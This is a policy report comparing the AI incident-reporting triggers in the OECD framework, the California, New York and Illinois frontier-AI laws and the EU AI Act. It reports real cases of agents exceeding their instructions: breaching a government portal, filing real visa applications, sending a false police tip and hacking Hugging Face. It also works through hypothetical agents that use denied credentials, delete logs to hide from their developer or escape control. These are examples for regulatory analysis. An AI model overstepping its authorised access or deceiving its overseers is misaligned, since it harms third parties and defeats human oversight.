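# Defining What Counts as a Reportable Safety Finding at AI Developers

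## What a reporting rule has to specify

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority that an AI system has caused harm or has shown a danger of doing so. Public health, finance and nuclear safety have had comparable duties for decades, but they are new for AI. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that contain one, and US federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026. Each of these texts must include a reporting trigger, the passage that states which event or piece of information sets off the duty to report.

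The laws mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. US state laws identify them by the computing power used in training. California's threshold is more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* These companies run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations now involve agents, which are models connected to software tools so that they can run programs, log in to websites or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. Developers also use models internally, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it.

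Governments ask for reports because developers usually see a danger first. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the organisations building frontier systems have significant access to the information others need to manage the risks. The gap between what developers and outsiders know is widest for internal use. Outsiders can learn about a released model from sources such as user complaints, academic research and press coverage, but they have no such sources for a model that only employees can use. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators then know only what the company decides to disclose, whereas US nuclear inspectors work on site and read the monitoring data themselves. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies sometimes use models internally for a long time before release, and may have commercial reasons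 never to release the best ones.

A developer may also prefer to say nothing. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly those facts. Fischer and Presta (2026) recount one case of delay in *AI Goes Off Script*, in which OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

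Legislators also want disclosure as a source of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve co-authors, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed, and it presents mandatory disclosure as a way to learn more in the meantime. But developers do not see every risk. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) argues that many risks depend on context and may appear only once a model is in use, where a hospital or a customer could notice them first.

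### Four things a rule can ask for

A rule can require reports of harmful events, near misses, vulnerabilities, or test results. A near miss is an event that did no harm but created a foreseeable risk of it. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A test result might show, for instance, that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen. Test results are one kind of safety finding, the wider term for any information a developer holds about a danger from its model.

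Harm events and near misses happen on a date, so a reporting deadline can run from them. A vulnerability persists until someone repairs it. A test result is a claim about a model, and a better test may overturn it. In 2025 Anthropic had a voluntary commitment to report this last type of finding, even if no accident had happened. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's "ASL-2" standard, one of its graded sets of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, treats early results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as something developers may share informally with government, and keeps formal incident reporting separate.

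Writers define "incident" differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) uses the word for events that caused or could have caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions many governments borrow, distinguishes events that caused harm from those that could have.

### The OECD's definitions and its reporting form

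Perset and Aranda (2024) set out the OECD's definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An event or circumstance, or a series of events, counts as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of four harms:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
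- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined the same way as an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Near misses therefore count as hazards. A "serious" incident involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. They also recognize that small incidents can add up to a serious one, and that harm can arise during development, before wide release.

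Of the four things a rule can ask for, "incident" matches the harm event and "hazard" covers most of the rest. A "circumstance" can be a standing weakness, and under the OECD text, elements of a system's design, training and operating context are possible hazards. That breadth suits a research database but would make a legal duty hard to apply, since almost any capable model has some feature that could plausibly lead to harm.

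The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 criteria for incident reports from 88 candidates found in four existing resources. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The severity field runs from hazard to disaster, so the same form covers near misses and fatal accidents. The date of first occurrence is optional. The framework gives countries comparable records, but it sets no threshold above which a developer must file and no deadline for filing.

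*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe and a consequence for failing to report. National law has to supply these, and often there is no such law. Of the four policy areas the paper covers, serious incident reporting is the only one where the most common finding is that no rule exists.

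### The seven parts of a trigger

The table divides the trigger further, into seven parts. It includes the deadline because the deadline's starting point depends on what the developer knows. The right-hand column gives an example of each part from an invented rule.

| Part | What it settles | Setting in the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing reported | Harm event, near miss, vulnerability or test result | Any event in which a model breaks its operator's instructions, harmful or not |
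| Severity | How grave it must be | The model gets past a security control |
| Causal link | How closely the AI must be tied to it | The model's action was the main cause |
| Knowledge standard | How sure the developer must be | Reasonable belief |
| Exclusions | What stays out even if it meets the other parts | None |
| Deadline | How long the developer has, and from when | 15 days from reasonable belief |
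| Who decides | Whose judgement settles whether the test is met | The developer, with records open to the regulator |

Suppose that on 1 March a developer tests an agent by having it repair a copy of a customer database. The instructions restrict the agent to its own account. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old settings file, logs in with it and finishes the repair. The copy holds no real customer data and nobody is hurt. An automatic monitor flags the login that day, an engineer reads the log on 4 March, and on 10 March a review confirms that the agent broke its instructions. Under the invented rule the developer must file a report, probably by 19 March.

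A rule that covered only harm events would not require a report here. Under a near-miss rule, the answer would depend on the company's network. The risk was foreseeable if the same password also opened the live database, and probably was not if the test machine had no outside connection. Under a vulnerability rule, the reportable finding would be the readable password file, or the model's tendency to use credentials it has been denied, rather than the login. A test-result rule might require the developer to report how often the model does this, say in 3 of 200 runs. Those three runs raise the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved.

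A real case from 2026 resembles the invented one. According to Hoefer, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. The October federal guidance calls such events control incidents. The category covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or oversight, even if they affect nobody outside the company.

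A rule can define severity by the harm done, the harm that was possible or the safeguard that failed. The invented rule uses the failed safeguard. If it instead used California's measure of catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, the password test would fall far below the threshold. Other measures fall between these two. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which combine several measures, including 100,000 affected clients, a duration of 24 hours and €100,000 in losses. The password test would score zero on all of these.

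In the example, the cause is hard to assign to the AI system alone, because an employee left the password in the file. The OECD form would let a reporter tick both "direct cause" for the AI system and "human error", but a rule that requires the model to be the main cause would make the reporter choose between them. If someone had planted text in the settings file telling the agent to log in, an adversary would have directed the action, so the federal guidance would no longer class the event as a control incident, though it might still be a cybersecurity incident.

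The date a report is due depends on the knowledge standard as well as the deadline. A fifteen-day deadline would end on 16 March if counted from the event itself, 19 March if counted from the engineer's reading of the log, and 25 March if counted from the confirmed review. The gap between an event and its discovery can be much longer. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A deadline counted from discovery would not have started until late September, and it never starts for a developer that does not look for incidents. Automatic monitoring only partly solves this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A short deadline also requires the developer to report before it understands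 what happened. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings in the Australian case instead of finishing its investigation first.

An exclusion for "conduct during evaluations" would exempt the password test from reporting. A narrower exclusion, limited to tests designed to provoke the behaviour, would exempt it if engineers had planted the password to see whether the agent took it, but not if the password was there by accident during a repair exercise. Other exclusions depend on the field of use. When Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten AI incidents, they excluded a military targeting case before assessing the harm.

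A reporting rule also has to specify who decides whether a finding is reportable. If the developer does, an engineer may conclude on 4 March that the agent was merely being resourceful and close the file. The regulator would then have no report to review. Kwon and Casper find this arrangement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for a new assessment after a "material" change in a model's capabilities but lets the provider determine what is material. Giving the regulator access to records, as the invented rule does, at least lets it check the decision later.

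### Narrow and vague definitions

A narrow definition clearly excludes some findings, while a vague one leaves reasonable readers disagreeing about which findings it covers. People often complain of both at once, but a definition can have either fault without the other.

Numerical thresholds are the clearest case of a narrow definition. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which clearly falls below both of California's thresholds. Legislators may intend such a result. A California Assembly analysis records amendments that limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. Gomez and colleagues also cite the EU phrase "serious harm to a person's health" as vague, because it gives developers no measurable point at which harm becomes serious. Kwon and Casper make a similar complaint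 about the word "extensively", which is undefined even though duties concerning internal use depend on it in both California and New York.

Both problems arose in 2026, after OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the breach reportable under the EU's definition, while Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it.

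Narrow rules and vague rules need different fixes. If a narrow rule leaves something out, a developer that does not report it has complied, and only changing the rule will get it reported. If the rule is vague, a developer that does not report something may have read the rule honestly, read it to suit itself, or broken it, and an outsider cannot tell which without seeing the developer's records. Guidance and worked examples can make a vague rule clearer, but they can also narrow it. For example, the word "significant" in the federal guidance leaves room to argue about the password test. One reader will say that logging in as an administrator against instructions is significant in itself, and another that nothing done on a copy with no real data can be significant. Replacing the word with "gave access to the personal data of more than 1,000 people" would end the argument, but it would also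 clearly exclude the password test.

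## Harm thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving their models, and it lists four kinds. New York has since copied the list in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois copied it in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The three definitions match almost word for word, so any gap in California's also appears in the other two.

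### Incidents that require injury or mass harm

One kind of critical safety incident concerns a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 covers unauthorized access to the weights, changes to them and exfiltration (copying them out), but only if death or bodily injury results. A minor injury to one person is enough, but theft alone is not reportable. If thieves copied a model in January and used it in June to disable a hospital's computers, killing a patient, the developer would have nothing to report under this heading until June, and then only if it connected the death to the theft.

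A second kind is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

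- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

The condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as the other crimes. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid is supervising it, so the attack probably falls outside the definition even if it causes $2 billion in damage.

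SB 53 also excludes some risks whatever their size. Weapons instructions do not count if a substantially similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a larger software system if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares is not a loss of property. California's reporting duty does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

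It is less clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has materialized. Suppose a model helps a group make a nerve agent, and the attack kills 20 people and seriously injures 20 more. On a strict reading, the risk is that more than 50 people will be hurt, and that risk has not materialized. On a looser reading, any harm the attack did came from a catastrophic risk, because the attack could have hurt thousands. The strict reading fits the words better, but the California Legislature instructed courts to construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes, which favours the looser one. If the strict reading is right, no other category would cover the attack, since nobody stole the model and it did what its users asked.

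The third kind is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Again, injury to one person is enough, but property damage alone is not. If an agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the incident would meet neither this definition nor the billion-dollar threshold. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that obeys its user while breaking its developer's rules.

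### Deception of the developer

The remaining category is the only one that can apply before any harm has occurred. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In the invented password test, an agent repairing a copy of a database logged in as an administrator against its instructions. The login appeared in the log, so the agent deceived nobody and this category would not apply. Deleting the log entry would seem to be a deceptive technique, though the laws do not define the term. They also do not settle whether omitting the login from the agent's final summary would be enough.

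The deception must also be aimed at the developer. If a bank were running the same agent and it deleted entries from the bank's logs, the category would not apply, because the bank's monitoring would have failed rather than the developer's. The wording seems to cover failed attempts, because it requires a model to use deception "to subvert" the controls but not to succeed. But a developer that caught the attempt could argue that its controls worked and so the risk had not increased.

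Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies depends on the test's purpose. A database repair exercise is not designed to make a model hide its actions, so the exclusion would not apply to the deleted log entry. It would apply if engineers had set up the exercise to see whether the agent would tamper with its logs, however alarming the result. If they had planted the password only to see whether the agent would use it, the exclusion probably would not cover the log deletion, because the test was designed to elicit something else. Nor does the exclusion cover deception during ordinary training, which is not part of an evaluation. The exclusion makes sense because developers run such tests to produce deception, and a duty to report every success would discourage testing or overwhelm the regulator with reports. Large developers must in any case send the state periodic summaries of their assessments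 of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may draw on those results. The drawback is that the evidence of a test's purpose is usually in the developer's own files.

The condition about increased risk is the hardest to apply. "Catastrophic risk" already means a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, and the developer has to judge whether one episode shows that this risk has materially increased. The laws set no baseline, so the developer could compare the risk with that of the previous model or with what the company believed the day before. Engineers could honestly disagree about the same episode. One might reason that a model that hides from its monitors is closer to evading control, the last of the three listed kinds of conduct. Another might reply that a deleted line on an isolated test machine adds nothing to the chance of 50 deaths. The condition is also hard to apply to repeated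 behaviour. If earlier tests had shown that the model conceals its actions, a new episode might confirm a known risk without showing a higher one, and the developer could conclude that it had nothing to report.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The three states diverge more on procedure than on the definition.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
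| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
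| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Regulator's power over reporting rules | Can accept equivalent federal standards | General power to make rules, including extra reporting requirements | Can accept equivalent federal standards |
| First public-sector summary of incidents due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

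The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the reporting window and the "reasonable belief" standard among the main differences between California and New York. If the password test were a critical safety incident, California's deadline would fall on 19 March if "discovering" the incident means reading the log, or 25 March if it means confirming the breach. California's law does not define the term. In New York and Illinois, the deadline would fall on 7 March, three days after the engineer read the log, provided that the log contained enough to support a reasonable belief. The standard in these two states is more objective because the deadline runs from when a developer learns the relevant facts, even if nobody there has concluded that an incident occurred.

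New York's law sets one 72-hour period from the developer's determination and another from the facts that support a reasonable belief, and joins them with "or". The sensible reading is that the earlier period governs, because a developer that could choose would always wait for its own determination, and the second period would have no effect. The Illinois law uses only reasonable belief, so it doesn't have this ambiguity.

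A developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident creates an immediate danger of death or serious injury. This duty applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. A developer that learned that thieves had copied its model and planned to attack a water system the next day would therefore have no duty under these provisions to warn anyone. Before anyone was injured, the 24-hour period could start only with deception of the developer or a catastrophe that had damaged property.

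Each state requires a report to include the date of the incident, which is optional on the OECD's form, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms must also record whether the incident involved internal use. The laws do not require a cause, a severity rating or a plan to prevent a recurrence. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, which makes the 72-hour deadline easier to meet. Because developers must explain why an incident qualifies, the state receives their reasons for reporting it, but it receives nothing about decisions not to report, and none of the three laws expressly requires developers to record those decisions. The agencies must review developers' reports and may also review reports filed by members of the public.

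All three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders will have to rely on the annual summaries, which contain only anonymized and aggregated information. The first is due in California on 1 January 2027.

Every frontier developer must report, but only a "large" one, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, faces a civil penalty for failing to. A smaller company that trained a model above the computing threshold would break the law by not reporting, but these provisions would not penalize it. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the state attorney general can seek it.

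Unlike California and New York, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers the part of the Act on the developer's published safety framework, not the part on incident reporting. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents, and the company must comply with it, so an auditor could examine incident reporting indirectly. The duty to report incidents begins when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, because the enacted text sets no later date for it, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many substantive obligations begin in 2028.

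New York's regulator has the most room to adapt. It can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. It could therefore require reports of things other than critical safety incidents, though it could not rewrite the statutory definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This formal process for keeping the Act current does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which triggers reporting. Illinois gives its agency no general rulemaking power, although the agency can recommend amendments in its annual report.

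Each state also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least substantially equivalent. The standard can come from a law or a guidance document. New York requires developers that do this to send the state copies of their federal reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits.

### Earlier drafts covered increased risk

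The first version of California's duty did not depend on injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have required reports of any "artificial intelligence safety incident". That meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, releases or gains unauthorized access to the weights, or they escape;
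- technical or administrative controls suffer a critical failure;
- someone uses a model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A report could be due before any such harm occurred. The deadline was 72 hours, under the reasonable-belief standard that New York and Illinois later adopted.

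New York's legislators started from a similar definition. The bill they first passed, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), covered any known critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm. These were close to the four in SB 1047, except that any unauthorized use of a frontier model could qualify. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate website relied on increased risk alone.

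SB 1047 required an incident to increase the risk, while the New York bill required it to provide evidence that the risk was higher. A test in which a model tries to copy itself to another computer may not increase the danger, but may show that the model was more dangerous than its developer thought. New York's wording could cover that result if the test counted as an "incident", but SB 1047's probably could not. The deception category in the enacted laws uses the word "demonstrates", which is closer to the New York bill, but the exclusion for evaluations removes many of the tests that would supply the evidence.

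An earlier version of SB 53 defined reportable incidents more broadly. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version in which unauthorized access to model weights was reportable even if no one was harmed. Loss of control counted if it damaged property, and deception of the developer counted without any showing that it increased catastrophic risk. The table applies the successive definitions to five hypothetical events.

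| Event | SB 1047 | RAISE as first passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | The three enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and have not yet used them | If this increases the risk of critical harm | If this is evidence of increased risk | Yes | No |
| A model openly escapes control and does $200 million in damage, with no injuries | If this increases the risk of critical harm | If this is evidence of increased risk | Yes | No |
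| An agent logs in as an administrator against instructions, without hiding it | If this increases the risk of critical harm | If this is evidence of increased risk | No | No |
| An agent deletes log entries to hide from its developer during ordinary work | If this increases the risk of critical harm | If this is evidence of increased risk | Yes | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
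| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | Probably not | Arguably | No | No |

The definition of catastrophic risk changed over the same summer. Lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 widened it, but other changes narrowed it. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text covers only a single incident. If many copies of a model stole $1 billion through thousands of small frauds over a year, the July wording would have let a regulator add them up. The July text also included models that "assist in a cyberattack", which would have covered a model helping a criminal who directed an attack on a power grid. For other crimes, the July text required the model to act with "limited human intervention", while the enacted text requires it to act without meaningful human oversight,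 intervention or supervision.

SB 53's separate chapter on whistleblowers retains one piece of the older wording, which counts property damage from stolen weights as a critical safety incident, so the Act gives the same term two meanings.

### Reasons for the change, and the objections

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September analysis that legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. The change to the incident definition was one of many concessions. The amendments also dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum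 penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Newsom had set the direction when he vetoed SB 1047. In the passage quoted in the July analysis, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to rules without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. This objection to regulating ahead of the evidence is weaker against incident reporting, which is one way a government obtains evidence.

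New York Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the legislature's bill lacked specificity. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed to adopt much of California's language while keeping some provisions of their own, and she signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment may make compliance easier for developers that operate in several states. The law firm lists three changes: the revenue threshold, the lower penalties (down from $10 million and $30 million) and the later start date. It omits the new incident definition, which changed what developers must report more than any of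 those three did.

Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, add that Hochul wanted to soften companies' liability by letting them cite factors that third parties controlled. The final text allows a large developer to argue that someone else was responsible for an incident. But the bill the legislature first passed contained nearly the same clause, so this was not much of a concession.

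The complaint about specificity is partly justified for the original definition. Agents often take steps that no user requested, so the first of the four kinds of event could describe much of their ordinary work. The bill narrowed this only by requiring evidence of an increased risk, and it did not specify how large the increase had to be. A company might have reported constantly or hardly ever, depending on how cautious it was.

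The amendment solved this mainly by narrowing the definition. Death and bodily injury are easier to establish than a change in risk, but the legislators could have written a specific definition without requiring either. For example, SB 53's July text made the theft of a model's weights reportable with no test of harm or risk. That rule is clearer than the enacted version, which also requires the developer to trace an injury back to the theft, because a theft is a definite event with a date. The lawmakers kept a vague test in the one category that still covers danger before harm, because "materially increased catastrophic risk" is no easier to measure than the phrase it replaced in New York.

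Critics, including Gomez and colleagues, argue that the harm thresholds exclude serious events. One example is the Hugging Face breach, which California officials placed below the threshold. The timing of reports is also a problem. SB 53's findings describe incident reports as a way for the government to respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public, but three of the law's four incident categories require a report only after harm has occurred.

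Supporters of the final laws can answer that incident reports are only one source of information. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, from the New York State Senate, emphasizes the provisions New York kept that go beyond California's law, including a dedicated office funded by fees on developers. These requirements give regulators more information and, in New York, more staff to review it, but they do not replace prompt notice of a particular event. A developer whose model weights were stolen the week after a release could comply with all of them and still not tell the state about the theft until it had led to harm.

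## The European Union's "serious incident" and its causal link

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, covers more kinds of harm than the three state laws, and it applies even if nobody stole the model or lost control of it. One death is enough if an AI system's error led to it. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction involving an AI system counts as a "serious incident" if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to one of these outcomes:

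- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties in EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's wording is close to the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, but the OECD counts only serious violations of rights. The EU's third item omits the word "serious", so on its face it covers any breach of data-protection or discrimination law that an AI system causes.

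The Act does not define "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes an interpretation, but it covers only high-risk systems. These are AI tools for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI safety components of regulated products such as lifts.

### How serious the harm must be

The draft takes its test for serious harm to health from EU guidance on medical devices. Such harm can include a life-threatening illness, a temporary impairment of a body function, or a new or longer hospital stay. A clinically relevant increase in the length of an operation could also count. Psychological illness qualifies if it keeps a person from significant activities, including day-to-day functioning.

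A disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible as well as serious, which rules out most outages. The Commission's examples include contaminated water, patient records that nobody can reconstruct, and a power substation that would take years to replace. If an AI system caused a three-day national blackout, the blackout itself would probably not qualify, although any deaths it caused would count separately. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a lower threshold because it requires operators to report incidents that are merely capable of causing severe disruption.

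For fundamental rights, the Commission's draft would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. That aim is sensible, but the Act's definition does not mention scale, and the draft gives no number for it. A provider that knows its tool unlawfully rejected 40 people would have to guess whether it must report this.

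The draft's test for serious property damage is confusing. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, though it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A warehouse robot that crushed a €300 phone would meet both conditions. However, a footnote makes scale and monetary value relevant to seriousness in general, and on that basis the phone would surely not count. For environmental damage, the draft relies on other EU directives, under which seriousness depends on the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

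### A wrong scan and a doctor's decision

The words "directly or indirectly" matter most when a person acts on an AI system's output. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The system's error still counts as an indirect cause of the harm, even though the doctor made the diagnosis.

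Under the draft, an error is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. Nobody can rerun events to check this, so the draft also accepts a probability. But it gives two standards for how likely it must be that the harm would not have occurred without the error, "reasonably likely" and "more probable".

A hypothetical case shows the difference between a reasonable likelihood and more probable than not. Scan-reading software marks a chest scan as clear, a radiologist sends the patient home, and the patient dies a year later of a tumour that was visible on the scan. Suppose the hospital's radiologists find 80% of such tumours without the software, and early treatment saves 60% of the patients whose tumours they find. The chance that this patient would have lived without the error is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, which is a reasonable likelihood but just short of more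 probable than not. If early treatment saved 70%, the chance would be 56% and the error would meet both tests. A provider would rarely have such numbers within days of hearing about a death.

The Commission would exclude harm from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but include harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the radiologist had loaded another patient's scan, the provider could argue that this was an unexpected error. Overreliance is harder to exclude, because a provider can easily foresee that a busy doctor would trust the software.

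Another of the Commission's examples of indirect causation is a person who is refused a loan because of a wrong credit score. The refusal satisfies the causal test, but a single refusal does not interfere with rights on a large scale, so the provider would not have to report it on that ground.

The scan would seldom lead to a report under the AI Act either. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, and for medical devices the Act's high-risk reporting duty covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The provider would report the death under medical device law instead. The Commission describes a similar limit for AI systems that help to run electricity, water, gas, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because other EU laws already require reports about those services. The infrastructure category therefore adds few reports about the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure.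 However, the draft is inconsistent, because another passage treats some incidents reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act too.

### Two duties to report

The European Union's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the member state where the incident occurred. Providers must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough. It is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. The Commission's draft would apply the two-day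 limit to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident.

It is unclear what a provider must be aware of before the longest permitted period starts. Suppose the software company learns of the patient's death on 1 June but has no reason to connect it to the scan until an expert's report arrives on 20 June. If awareness of the death is enough, the company must report by 11 June. If the company must also know that its software may have contributed, it has until 30 June. The later date fits the definition better, because a death is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it. But under that reading, a company has a reason to investigate slowly. The Act reduces this problem by letting providers submit an incomplete report first.

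Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system, must inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. The provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

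Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. Providers must report "without undue delay", but Article 55 sets no deadline in days and does not state what a provider must know before it has to report.

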